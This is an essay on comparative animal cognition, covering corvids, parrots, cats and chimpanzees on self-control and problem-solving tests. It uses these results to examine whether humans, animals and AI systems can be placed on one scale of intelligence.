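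In 2014, *The evolution of self-control*, by Evan MacLean and colleagues, compared 567 animals from 36 species on this task and a second one, called A-not-B. In A-not-B, as in the tamarins' test with two barriers, the animal has to search where the food has just gone and not where it used to be. Brain volume was the best predictor of a species' success, and brain size relative to body mass had no significant effect across the whole sample. Brain mass had also predicted primates' memory of hidden food better than EQ did. These results suggested that absolute brain size might predict ability across a wide range of animals, though 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds.

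Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three more bird species. They tested five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, a species famous for using tools, with ten trials per bird. They left out the A-not-B task because they distrusted it. Each animal in the 2014 study had only one trial of it, and nine species, including three of the seven bird species, had not done it. Other researchers had also found that New Caledonian crows did much better at A-not-B after training to follow a person's hand movements, a skill that has little to do with self-restraint.

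| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377 | 99% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96% |
| Bonobo | 341 | 95% |
| Coyote | 85 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 127 | 77% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 77% |

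Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Brain volume does not predict this skill across birds and mammals together. Among the ten bird species tested by then, though, those with larger brains tended to score higher.

The tie between ravens and chimpanzees at 100% may only mean that the task was too easy to separate them. The ravens had also all been familiar with transparent surfaces from a young age, an advantage that some of the other species may have lacked. Four of the seven bird species in the 2014 study, including zebra finches and song sparrows, improved significantly over their ten trials. Kabadayi and colleagues suspect that these birds were still learning about transparent barriers during the test.

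### Parrots and cats

Neuron counts still appeared to link brains to ability. When researchers reanalysed the apes, monkeys and corvids together, success on the cylinder task roughly rose with the number of neurons in the pallium. Parrots were a good next test because their brains are at least as large as those of crows and ravens and just as densely packed with neurons.

In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017), Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested 38 parrots of four species. The parrots were right on 45% of trials on average, compared with 96% for the three corvids. Scores by species ranged from 33% for blue-headed macaws to 59% for great green macaws. Unfamiliarity with transparent walls probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the parrots had spent two months working with people through a Plexiglas panel.

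The videos of the failures are more informative than the scores. Many of the macaws' touches were nowhere near the food, as if the birds were examining the tube. When the team counted only touches aimed at the food as errors, the great green macaws' score rose from 59% to 77% and the blue-throated macaws' from 51% to 67%. The scores of African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws hardly changed, so their mistakes were mostly real attempts to reach through the wall. But all the birds of those two species were about a year old and may not have finished developing. Great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial on, but an average over ten trials doesn't distinguish a quick learner from an animal with moderate restraint.

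In *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018) varied the cylinder rather than the animals. Eight pet cats did the task with four cylinders, two large and two small, in glass and in plastic. The cats could put their heads into a large cylinder but had to fish the food out of a small one with a paw.

The cats were right 98.75% of the time with large glass, 97.5% with large plastic, 83.75% with small glass and 73.75% with small plastic. The highest score would place cats above bonobos and gorillas, and the lowest would place them below macaques, dogs and wolves. The 25-point gap between the cats' best and worst cylinders is larger than the 23-point gap between first and tenth place in the 2014 ranking. Practice can't explain the cats' gap, because they did the large glass cylinder first and the large plastic one last.

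In two further experiments, seven of the cats did better when the food was farther behind a barrier and when openings were wider. With the food right against a flat transparent barrier, they went round correctly on only 47% or 63% of trials, depending on the barrier's length. With the food 4.5 centimetres behind it, they scored at least 95%. In tests with transparent boxes, they scored 97–99% with wide openings and 84–87% with narrow ones. A species' place in the ranking can therefore depend on how well the tube fits its head and paws.

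### What the cylinder measures

The title of MacLean's study calls the ability self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects that self-control requires a choice between two known rewards, the better of which takes more time or effort to get. A child who leaves one marshmallow alone to get two later shows self-control. An animal at the cylinder has no second reward to turn down, so Beran classes the task as behavioural inhibition, which means holding back a movement. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, acknowledge the difference but still use "self-control" as a blanket term.

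The distinction affects the results. Great apes, corvids and parrots all do well at waiting for a better reward, yet parrots fail the cylinder task. Perhaps the skill it tests is not a basic one that waiting depends on, or perhaps the task measures something else in parrots. Kabadayi and colleagues list several things it might measure, including speed of learning, curiosity about objects and the ability to carry a rule over from an opaque tube to a clear one. Experiments on marmosets support the last of these. Getting round a clear barrier depended on both restraint and transferring the rule, and different brain regions handled the two.

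In *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025), Dunbar and Shultz argue that the cylinder task mainly tests causal reasoning, because the animal has to understand that the way to the food is through the end. When they reanalyzed the 2014 data, they found no significant difference on the task between birds, rodents, carnivores, lemurs, and monkeys and apes. Some of these groups contained only one or two species, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

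On the A-not-B test, by contrast, only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and the seven Asian elephants failed badly despite their enormous brains. Dunbar and Shultz also cite figures from the original study, in which scores were related to brain size among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. They take this as a sign that only monkeys and apes have a more demanding form of restraint. On the cylinder test, at least, scores were also linked to brain size in the ten species of birds, although including four species of large-brained parrots with low scores would weaken that link considerably.

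The 2014 study used two tasks to measure one ability, but their results differ on which animals have it. The corvids' results are still impressive, since a jackdaw goes round to the end of the tube as reliably as a bonobo. They are good evidence that a small brain can manage this problem, but much weaker evidence about how intelligent jackdaws are.

### Ravens on the ape battery

A wider set of tasks gives a better idea of what ravens can do. Pika and colleagues adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery so that ravens could peck at their choice through wire mesh. They tested eight ravens, four pairs of siblings that two of the researchers had raised by hand. Seven of the birds did nine physical and six social tasks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old, and the eighth stopped taking part during the second round.

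The ravens did best on quantities and worst on space, the tasks with moving cups and trays. Pika and colleagues compared them with the chimpanzees and orangutans that had done the original battery. Ravens scored much like the apes on quantities and theory of mind, a little lower on causality and communication, and clearly lower on space. In the statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of getting a space item right were about 4.5 times a raven's, so if a raven got half of these items right, a chimpanzee would get about 82%. On causality, the chimpanzees' odds were only about 1.5 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

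The ravens' weak spatial results are odd because ravens live partly by hiding food and finding it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have treated the person moving the cups as a rival for the food. If so, the score reflects the social situation more than the birds' spatial ability. Nobody has tested this, for example by having a machine move the cups.

Ravens did about as well at 4 months as at 16, and the researchers conclude that the birds' skills were already "full-blown" at 4 months. The design makes that hard to establish. One researcher did most of the testing in the first two rounds and another did most of it in the last two, so the change of tester could have hidden an improvement with age. The birds were also repeating most of the tasks. The test of whether the gap between ravens and apes varied across domains gave a p-value of 0.059, which the researchers call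 significant although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Pika and colleagues' study shows that young ravens used to people can solve many of the same problems as adult apes. They also interpret the results as support for general intelligence in ravens, but equal averages on physical and social tasks do not show that, since two separate skills can be equally good. Evidence for a general factor would have to come from correlations between tasks, and eight birds are far too few for that. The parrots that failed the same tests may have done so partly because their testers had not raised them, so scores could depend heavily on an animal's relationship with its tester.

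### Did the crow plan?

Even when an animal clearly succeeds at a task, how it did so can remain open to dispute. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues published *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, an experiment that Bugnyar counts among the evidence that corvids plan ahead. Three critics, de Mahy, Esteve and Santariello, responded the next year with *New test, old problems*, and Boeckle's team replied. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, consider the exchange typical of a field that cannot agree on what would count as proof. Everyone accepts that the crows select tools they will need later, but they disagree about whether the crows have that later need in mind.

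A crow might take a tool only because that tool has often brought it food before. This explanation is less plausible if the bird picks different tools for different problems, which is why the word "specific" in the title matters. It remains possible, though, because the sight of a particular problem might become a cue for a particular tool. Barton and Barrett complain more generally that results like these are consistent with an inner picture of the future but can't rule out other mechanisms, so the standard of proof keeps changing.

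### Evolved twice, or different all along?

Many researchers attribute the likeness between corvids and apes to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Birds and bats, for example, both evolved flight, but birds fly with feathered wings and bats with skin stretched between their fingers. In a 2004 article, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that intelligence had evolved convergently in corvids and apes, and Emery asked elsewhere whether corvids were "feathered apes". On the strongest version of this view, a general ability to reason, plan and solve new problems evolved twice. The view resembles functionalism in philosophy, which holds that a mental process is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of, so a layered cortex, a clustered pallium or even an artificial system could carry out the same process.

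Barton and Barrett accept that distantly related animals have converged on similar behaviour, but they deny that this shows a shared underlying process. They also deny that researchers can separate cognition from an animal's senses and movements to compare it between species. They think the comparison is lopsided too, because researchers ask whether crows are feathered apes but not whether apes are wingless crows.

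Part of Barton and Barrett's case concerns the brain. A macaque's primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is 51% of the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% of the size of ours. These later areas expanded most in humans relative to macaques. They take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers as well as in sight, so Barton and Barrett ask where seeing is supposed to end and thinking begin.

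The body can affect what looks like a purely mental result. A baby that fails the A-not-B task may pass it with weights on its arms, or when standing instead of sitting. These changes should make no difference if the task only measured whether the baby had a stable idea of a hidden object. In another experiment, three primate species watched people do sleight-of-hand tricks, and their ability to predict the outcome varied with how well their own thumbs could oppose their fingers. The octopus is the extreme case, because most of its neurons are in its arms and an arm continues to explore after being severed.

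These examples are good evidence that bodies affect performance, but it is a much stronger claim that cognition and body cannot be separated. The cats' scores, for example, fit two explanations. Barton and Barrett could say that a cat's restraint is bound up with how it uses its head and paws. A defender of convergence could say that the small cylinder was a bad test, and that the cats' restraint became visible once the researchers fixed it. People can also plan a journey while sitting still, which looks like cognition without movement. Barton and Barrett reply that such planning uses the systems that guide action. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the plan itself is tied to one kind of body.

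The dispute affects how researchers can compare very different agents. If general intelligence evolved more than once, they can adapt a test to each agent's senses and limbs and compare the scores. A raven that equals a chimpanzee on several tests should then do well on others that chimpanzees pass. Premise 1 could hold across very different agents, although the scale would be hard to measure. If Barton and Barrett are right, researchers can infer little from a score about ability on other tasks, and there is no common scale for ravens and chimpanzees.

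Predictions from one task to another have a mixed record. Ravens did well on the cylinder task and later matched apes on most of the test battery, but not on the spatial tasks. Parrots are good at waiting for a better reward but did not pass the cylinder task.

Barton and Barrett don't object to calling behaviour intelligent, so researchers could still measure capability gaps without a common scale. But researchers would have to test each skill directly, in a form that suits the agent, because they couldn't safely infer it from the agent's brain size or its success at other tasks.

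## What separates humans from chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees are much easier to compare than ravens and chimpanzees, because humans and chimpanzees can be tested with the same cups and trays. Premise 2 treats the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a distance on one scale. If that is right, humans should lead by a similar margin on most kinds of problem. If humans are far ahead on some skills and no better on others, the size of the difference depends on which skills we count. We would then need to know what causes each lead before we could say whether a machine might have a similar lead over people.

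### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant did all 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet learned to read or do written arithmetic at school.

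The team tested two competing hypotheses. Under the general intelligence hypothesis, a bigger brain improves memory, learning and reasoning in general, so children should beat apes by as much on physical tasks as on social ones. Under the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and working out what they want. Children use these skills to learn what their group already knows, including its language and ways of counting, so an early lead in social skills grows into an adult lead in nearly everything. If this second hypothesis is right, toddlers should match apes on physical tasks and beat them on social ones.

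These are the average percentages of correct responses, with a selection of the tasks:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a hidden reward (object permanence) | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Following cups that swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding food by its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Raking in food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
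| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding a cue to where food is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing to get a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The totals match the cultural hypothesis almost perfectly, but the exact tie on physical tasks is partly due to how the tasks were weighted. The stick task had only one trial but makes up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, children average 80% on causality and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that humans may specialise in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

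The children's social lead over chimpanzees also depends heavily on one task, copying a solution, which had three trials and makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the lead falls from 38 points to about 20. That is still about four times their lead on the physical tasks other than the stick task (about 5 points), so a milder form of the cultural hypothesis still holds.

The tests may also have favoured human children on social tasks because a human ran all of them. The team replies that in earlier studies with these social tasks, it made no significant difference whether an animal dealt with a human or with one of its own species. The children were also shyer than the apes. But dogs, which people have bred to live with them, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, so some of the social score may reflect how well an animal reads humans in particular.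 Macaques also did better than apes on theory of mind, which is another reason not to take the battery as a precise measure of social understanding.

The ages matter even more for premise 2. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, with an average of 10, while the children were toddlers. The study shows which human skills develop early, but not how far human adults exceed chimpanzee adults. A supporter of general intelligence could accept every score and reply that a toddler's brain still has years to grow. The results are evidence against humans having an equal lead in every skill from the start, but humans could still develop a broad lead later.

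### Ayumu and the numerals

One well-known result seems to put chimpanzees ahead of human adults. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported on a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. His mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals. The researchers taught three mothers and their offspring to touch the numerals from 1 to 9 in order on a screen.

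In the main memory test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in scattered positions on a screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid, which a random guess gets right one time in 120. 210 milliseconds is too short to look around the screen, so the player has to take in all the numerals at a glance.

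Nine university students did worse as the numerals were shown for less time, but Ayumu did not. He was right on about 79% of trials even at 210 milliseconds, and no student came close to that. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. But Ai scored below the students' average, so the comparison with people rests on one exceptional animal.

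The students also had far less practice than Ayumu. Each did a single session of 50 trials, while Ayumu did ten sessions after long training with numerals. In Silberberg and Kearns (2009), *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, two people matched his accuracy after practising. In another experiment, published in 2010, two university students did substantially better than Ayumu after enough practice. These samples are too small to establish the human average, but they show that some human adults can do what Ayumu did. Vinding cites working memory as one respect in which chimpanzees beat humans, but this evidence doesn't support that.

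Students who hadn't practised lost to the chimpanzee Ayumu, but people who had practised equalled or beat him. Premise 2 depends on how far apart the two species are in ability. Scores that change this much with training are a poor measure of that, especially when they come from a handful of people and one exceptional chimpanzee.

### More of the same ability

The simplest account of human abilities is that humans have more of what other apes have. The human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and the extra neurons could support better memory and more complex thought. This account fits premise 2 best, because an AI with still more of the same ability would be farther along the same scale.

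In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) give a version of this account based on working memory capacity. They put the limit at 2 ± 1 items for chimpanzees and 7 ± 2 for human adults, and consider chimpanzees' performance comparable to a four- or five-year-old child's. Read first inferred the chimpanzee figure from differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts, which involves a nut, a hammer and an anvil.

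A modest increase in working memory could have large effects. For example, comparing one pair of things with another requires holding all four in mind at once. An animal that can hold only three will fail however hard it tries, even though the problem may be easy for one that can hold four. Steady growth in working memory would then look like a series of new abilities. Read and colleagues similarly argue that a larger working memory made recursive reasoning possible, in which one thought contains another, as in "she thinks that he knows".

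These numbers are uncertain. The figure of seven comes from the psychologist George Miller, and people reach it partly through learned methods such as grouping digits. Another psychologist, Nelson Cowan, estimates that a person can attend to about four items at once. If four is the fair comparison, the human advantage is twofold. Ayumu's memory for five numerals is also hard to reconcile with a limit of three items. He may have kept an image of the whole screen rather than a list of separate items. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his performance to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to retain a detailed picture of a scene.

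### A new kind of reasoning

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that humans differ from other animals in kind, not only in degree. They accept that many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as which of two objects is larger. But only humans, they argue, reason about relations between relations, where the things involved need not look alike. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The two pairs look different, but each consists of an animal and its home.

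Animals seem to pass a simple test of this ability. The researcher shows a sample pair, AA, and the animal has to choose BB over CD, because AA and BB are both pairs of identical items. When the sample is EF, the animal has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed versions with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger arrays of pictures.

Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any idea of sameness by judging how varied each display is and picking the one with a similar amount of variety. A standard measure of variety is entropy, in bits. If all the pictures are the same, the entropy is 0. If there are n pictures and all are different, it is log₂ n:

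- 16 different pictures: log₂ 16 = 4 bits
- 2 different pictures: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

An animal that relies on variety should therefore have trouble when an array of different pictures shrinks from 16 to 2, because the array's entropy falls from 4 bits to 1, much closer to the 0 bits of identical pictures. It should have no extra trouble with identical pictures, whose entropy is 0 at either size. Researchers tested this with two baboons and two people. When the sample had only two pictures, the baboons fell to chance if the pictures were different but did as well as before if they were identical. The change hardly affected the people.

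Other baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to combine these skills to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to reach 80% correct with new pairs. A person who had the concept "same" could apply it to the new task almost immediately.

The best evidence for analogy in an animal comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In tests reported in 1981, she judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, and she solved analogies between shapes. Later tests showed that she solved the shape analogies by counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two changes. By 2008 nobody had repeated the padlock result with Sarah or any other animal. Sarah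 also had a long history with the objects in that test, which makes it hard to know what she had learned about them.

Chimpanzees have done somewhat better with scale models. Seven of them watched a researcher hide a miniature can of soda in a model of a room, then looked for a real can in the room itself. Six did better than chance, but they could have done so by matching each miniature hiding place to the full-sized one by appearance. When all the hiding places looked the same and only position could guide the search, only two succeeded. The four positions never changed, so even those two may have learned them one by one. Children understand such models by the age of three.

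Penn and colleagues think language explains only part of these differences. They cite people with very little grammar who can still reason almost normally about causes and other people's thoughts. They also cite patients with a form of dementia who have trouble combining several relations even though their language is mostly intact.

Critics of Penn and colleagues question how sharp the divide is and where it comes from. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap looks like a break only because our closest relatives are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of small steps. It also says that tracing every human peculiarity to one trait is premature. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational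 thought, and suggests that animals might go further if they had the same experiences. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, finds the evidence against human-like reasoning in animals convincing, but asks whether external symbol systems cause the difference. If they do, part of the apparent difference between human and animal brains comes from humans having had these systems to work with.

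### Chimpanzees that change their minds

More recent experiments show chimpanzees doing some of what Penn and colleagues thought only humans could do. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), the animals had to find a piece of food using clues of different strength. The experiments took place at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, where Herrmann's team had also worked. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of the five experiments, according to *Chimps can do something that AI can’t* (Flam, 2025).

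In the first two experiments, according to ScienceAlert, the chimpanzee got a clue about one box, chose, then got a clue about the other box and chose again. One clue was strong (seeing the food) and the other was weak (hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs). The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first. That alone isn't very impressive, because an animal could do the same by following the most striking clue and forgetting the other.

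The third experiment therefore added a box with no clue and then removed the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had not forgotten that clue. In the fourth experiment, they gave more weight to the sound of a second piece of food dropping into a box than to a repeat of the same rattle, so they seemed to distinguish new evidence from repeated evidence.

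In the fifth and hardest experiment, a chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it, and the researcher then took out either a stone or a leaf. The stone explains the rattle and so removes the reason to expect food, but a leaf is too light to rattle. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, which then turned out either to have a picture of an apple stuck to it or to be clear. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk about this research, reports that the 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the new information undermined their original evidence. The effect was similar for sights and sounds. The leaf is a good control because a chimpanzee that gave up on any box containing something inedible would have switched as often after seeing the leaf as after seeing the stone.

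Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found related abilities in a simpler game. Chimpanzees were more willing to swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward when they had not seen which of two cups held the food. They also changed their choice appropriately when they learned what was in the other cup. This resembles the inference "it is in A or B, it is not in A, so it is in B", made without language.

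These results make it hard to argue that only humans reflect on their evidence. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about analogies, because every clue was about food in a box. No experiment tested whether the chimpanzees could apply what they understood about a misleading rattle to a problem that looked completely different.

A larger difference may be in how the two species use evidence from others. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which apes and five-year-old children peeked into boxes again when a second view conflicted with the first. When a partner disagreed with their choice, the children checked again but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. In the later study from Uganda, chimpanzees did respond to a competitor's choice. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when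 only they themselves had it. The results may differ because the chimpanzees in Uganda could see whether the competitor had evidence for its choice, but the effect was only just significant (p = 0.043). In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Schleihauf says the crucial human ingredient may be discussion, in which "we give and ask for reasons."

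### Knowledge that builds up

People can accumulate knowledge by discussing evidence and copying solutions. When knowledge and techniques build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, the result is called cumulative culture. Chimpanzee communities also differ in their customs, including how they use tools, but as Vinding notes, only humans keep improving on their ancestors' inventions.

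The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this central to his account of human success in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is Burke and Wills, explorers who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't follow all the steps the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. Although they were capable adults with large brains, they could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations. The method worked even if nobody understood the chemistry, as long as children copied it faithfully.

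The cultural account fits the difference in copying between children and chimpanzees (86% against 10%). It also explains why the capability gap between the species has widened over the last 50,000 years, as humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. Brain size cannot explain this, because neither species' brain has changed much in that time. Vinding points out that early humans presumably had roughly the same potential as we do to learn science and mathematics, but had no surrounding culture to teach them.

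Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy imagine a child who grows up alone on a desert island. They think the child's cognitive skills in adulthood would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". Penn and colleagues, who quote this passage, think the difference would still be large. Nobody can run this experiment, and an isolated child would be a poor test because human brains develop among people.

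But culture cannot be the whole explanation. The chimpanzees Ai and Sarah spent years among people who taught them symbols, and neither learned to do what an ordinary schoolchild can. Something in the human brain lets people learn so much from others. A larger working memory and a better ability to reason about relations are plausible candidates, since it is hard to learn a grammar or a long recipe without keeping several things in mind and seeing how they relate. The three accounts are therefore less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest, because a change in the brain may have made cumulative culture possible, and culture may then have produced most of the difference in what the two species can now do.

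That is a serious problem for premise 2 as it stands. The gap between humans and chimpanzees today is the effect of a larger ape brain multiplied by thousands of years of shared work. We can't infer from this gap how much more able a single human brain is, or how much difference it would make if a machine exceeded a human brain by the same amount.

### Could it happen again?

Vinding argues that the most important steps between chimpanzees and modern humans were from zero to one and so cannot recur. Humans went from no symbolic language to a rich one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. A future intelligence could improve on astronomers' already very accurate predictions of planetary orbits, for example, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having physics. On this view, even a very advanced AI would be doing more of what humans already do.

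The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares them to universal computers. Given enough time and memory, a laptop can carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, so the two differ only in speed and capacity. Deutsch thinks that, similarly, once a mind can create explanations, no other kind of mind can be as far above it as we are above chimpanzees. An AI might think faster or remember more, but he thinks people could make up for that with better tools.

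The biologist John Maynard Smith counted language as the last of eight major transitions in the history of life, which also include the origin of sexual reproduction. Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that once humans lived in large groups based on shared ideas, natural selection could no longer make them more intelligent. Even if he is right, engineers do not depend on natural selection to build more intelligent systems, and the list of eight past transitions gives little reason to think that there will never be another.

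Vinding is right that cumulative culture can begin only once, but huge capability gaps can still open afterward. The people of 1517 in Yudkowsky's air-conditioner example already had language, mathematics and technology that built on earlier technology. Nothing since then has been a zero-to-one step in Vinding's sense, but an army from 1517 would stand no chance against a modern one. The soldiers in both would have the same kind of brain, and the gap between them would come from five centuries of accumulation.

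An AI could open such a gap much faster if it could pass on knowledge better than humans do. Human teaching is slow and loses a lot. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A copy of a computer program starts with everything the original had learned. If one copy makes a discovery, the others can have it without years of study, and together they can draw on far more knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. If the cultural account of human success is right, this ability to share knowledge should worry us more than a somewhat larger artificial brain.

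Speed matters in a similar way. A mind that thought exactly like a human one but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. A person could eventually grasp any idea it had.

This is also the main weakness in Deutsch's argument as a source of comfort, because being able to do something in principle does not mean being able to do it in time. Anyone who knows long multiplication can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers. But this takes a million single-digit products, so a person who did one every second without sleeping would need more than eleven days, even before adding them up. A computer finishes in a fraction of a second. If the answer is needed within the hour, only the computer can supply it. Deutsch could reply that people can use the computer too, which is a good answer for multiplication but works less well if the computer is the agent whose conduct people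 are trying to judge.

Speed and copying have limits. An AI that thinks quickly still has to wait for a crop to grow or for patients in a drug trial to recover. The gap between AI and humans would therefore be wide in programming or mathematics and narrower in work that depends on slow physical processes. Such a gap couldn't be measured on a single scale, but it could still be large. The second half of premise 2 is more plausible if it is weakened to the claim that a large capability gap could separate AI from humans, whether or not it resembles the one between humans and chimpanzees.

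### How wide is the human range?

How soon such a gap might open depends partly on how much more capable the best human experts are than an unskilled person. In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander starts from Yudkowsky's view that the village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point on the scale of intelligence. If so, an AI that reaches the village idiot's level should pass Einstein very soon afterwards. Alexander then considers the opposite view, that humans are so far beyond other animals that the differences between people are also large.

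These are two sets of invented scores, the first as Vinding quotes it and the second from Alexander:

| | Rat or mouse | Chimpanzee | Village idiot | Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow human range | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Wide human range | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |

Suppose that AI takes ten years to get from the rodent to the chimpanzee and then keeps gaining the same number of points per year. It would get from the village idiot to Einstein in just over three years on the first scale and in 150 years on the second. Nobody measured these numbers, and progress may not be steady, but the example shows how much a forecast of AI progress can depend on an assumption about people.

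Alexander had found the narrow range convincing until he saw data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. Chess programs, for example, took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Chess skill, unlike general ability, also has a unit of measurement, the Elo point, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300 and the highest human rating at 2882, and he cites estimates of around 3600 for perfect play. On these figures, the human range is more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and perfect play.

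But a beginner and a champion differ mostly in training, so the range of chess skill between them reflects culture and practice as well as differences between brains. And 700 points is small only compared with 2,500. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 700 points lower is expected to score less than two points in a hundred games, so an agent can be fairly close to the human champion in rating and still beat the champion nearly every time.

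A wide range of human ability would give people more time between the first AI that is useful at some kind of work and the first that is better at it than anyone. Alexander also sees the wide range as bad news, because if evolution carried humans so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger just by adding more hydrogen.

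## Do AI systems fit on one scale with humans?

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each of which can be strong or weak. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is dim in other ways. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and he concludes that there is no single scale on which AI could surpass humans.

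He also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does a bit of everything will do none of it very well. He compares this with physical work. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly's argument about trade-offs doesn't rule out a general machine that outperforms people, because a machine can do worse than the best specialised machine and still do better than a person. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it is a better camera, calculator and map than most people owned in 1990. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, but an AI company can build another data centre. An AI that is bad at arithmetic can also use a calculator, as people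 do.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), gives a more careful argument against a single scale. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. If one weighting gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, an equally plausible one will give it a very different score. The ranking of baboons and macaques had the same problem, since it depended on how much each task counted.

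Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with surprising errors. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare this mistake to our own optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. The mistake would seem to put the classifier far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. Their reasoning also implies that a high score on an IQ test is little evidence of an AI's other abilities, even though IQ scores may go along with wider abilities in people.

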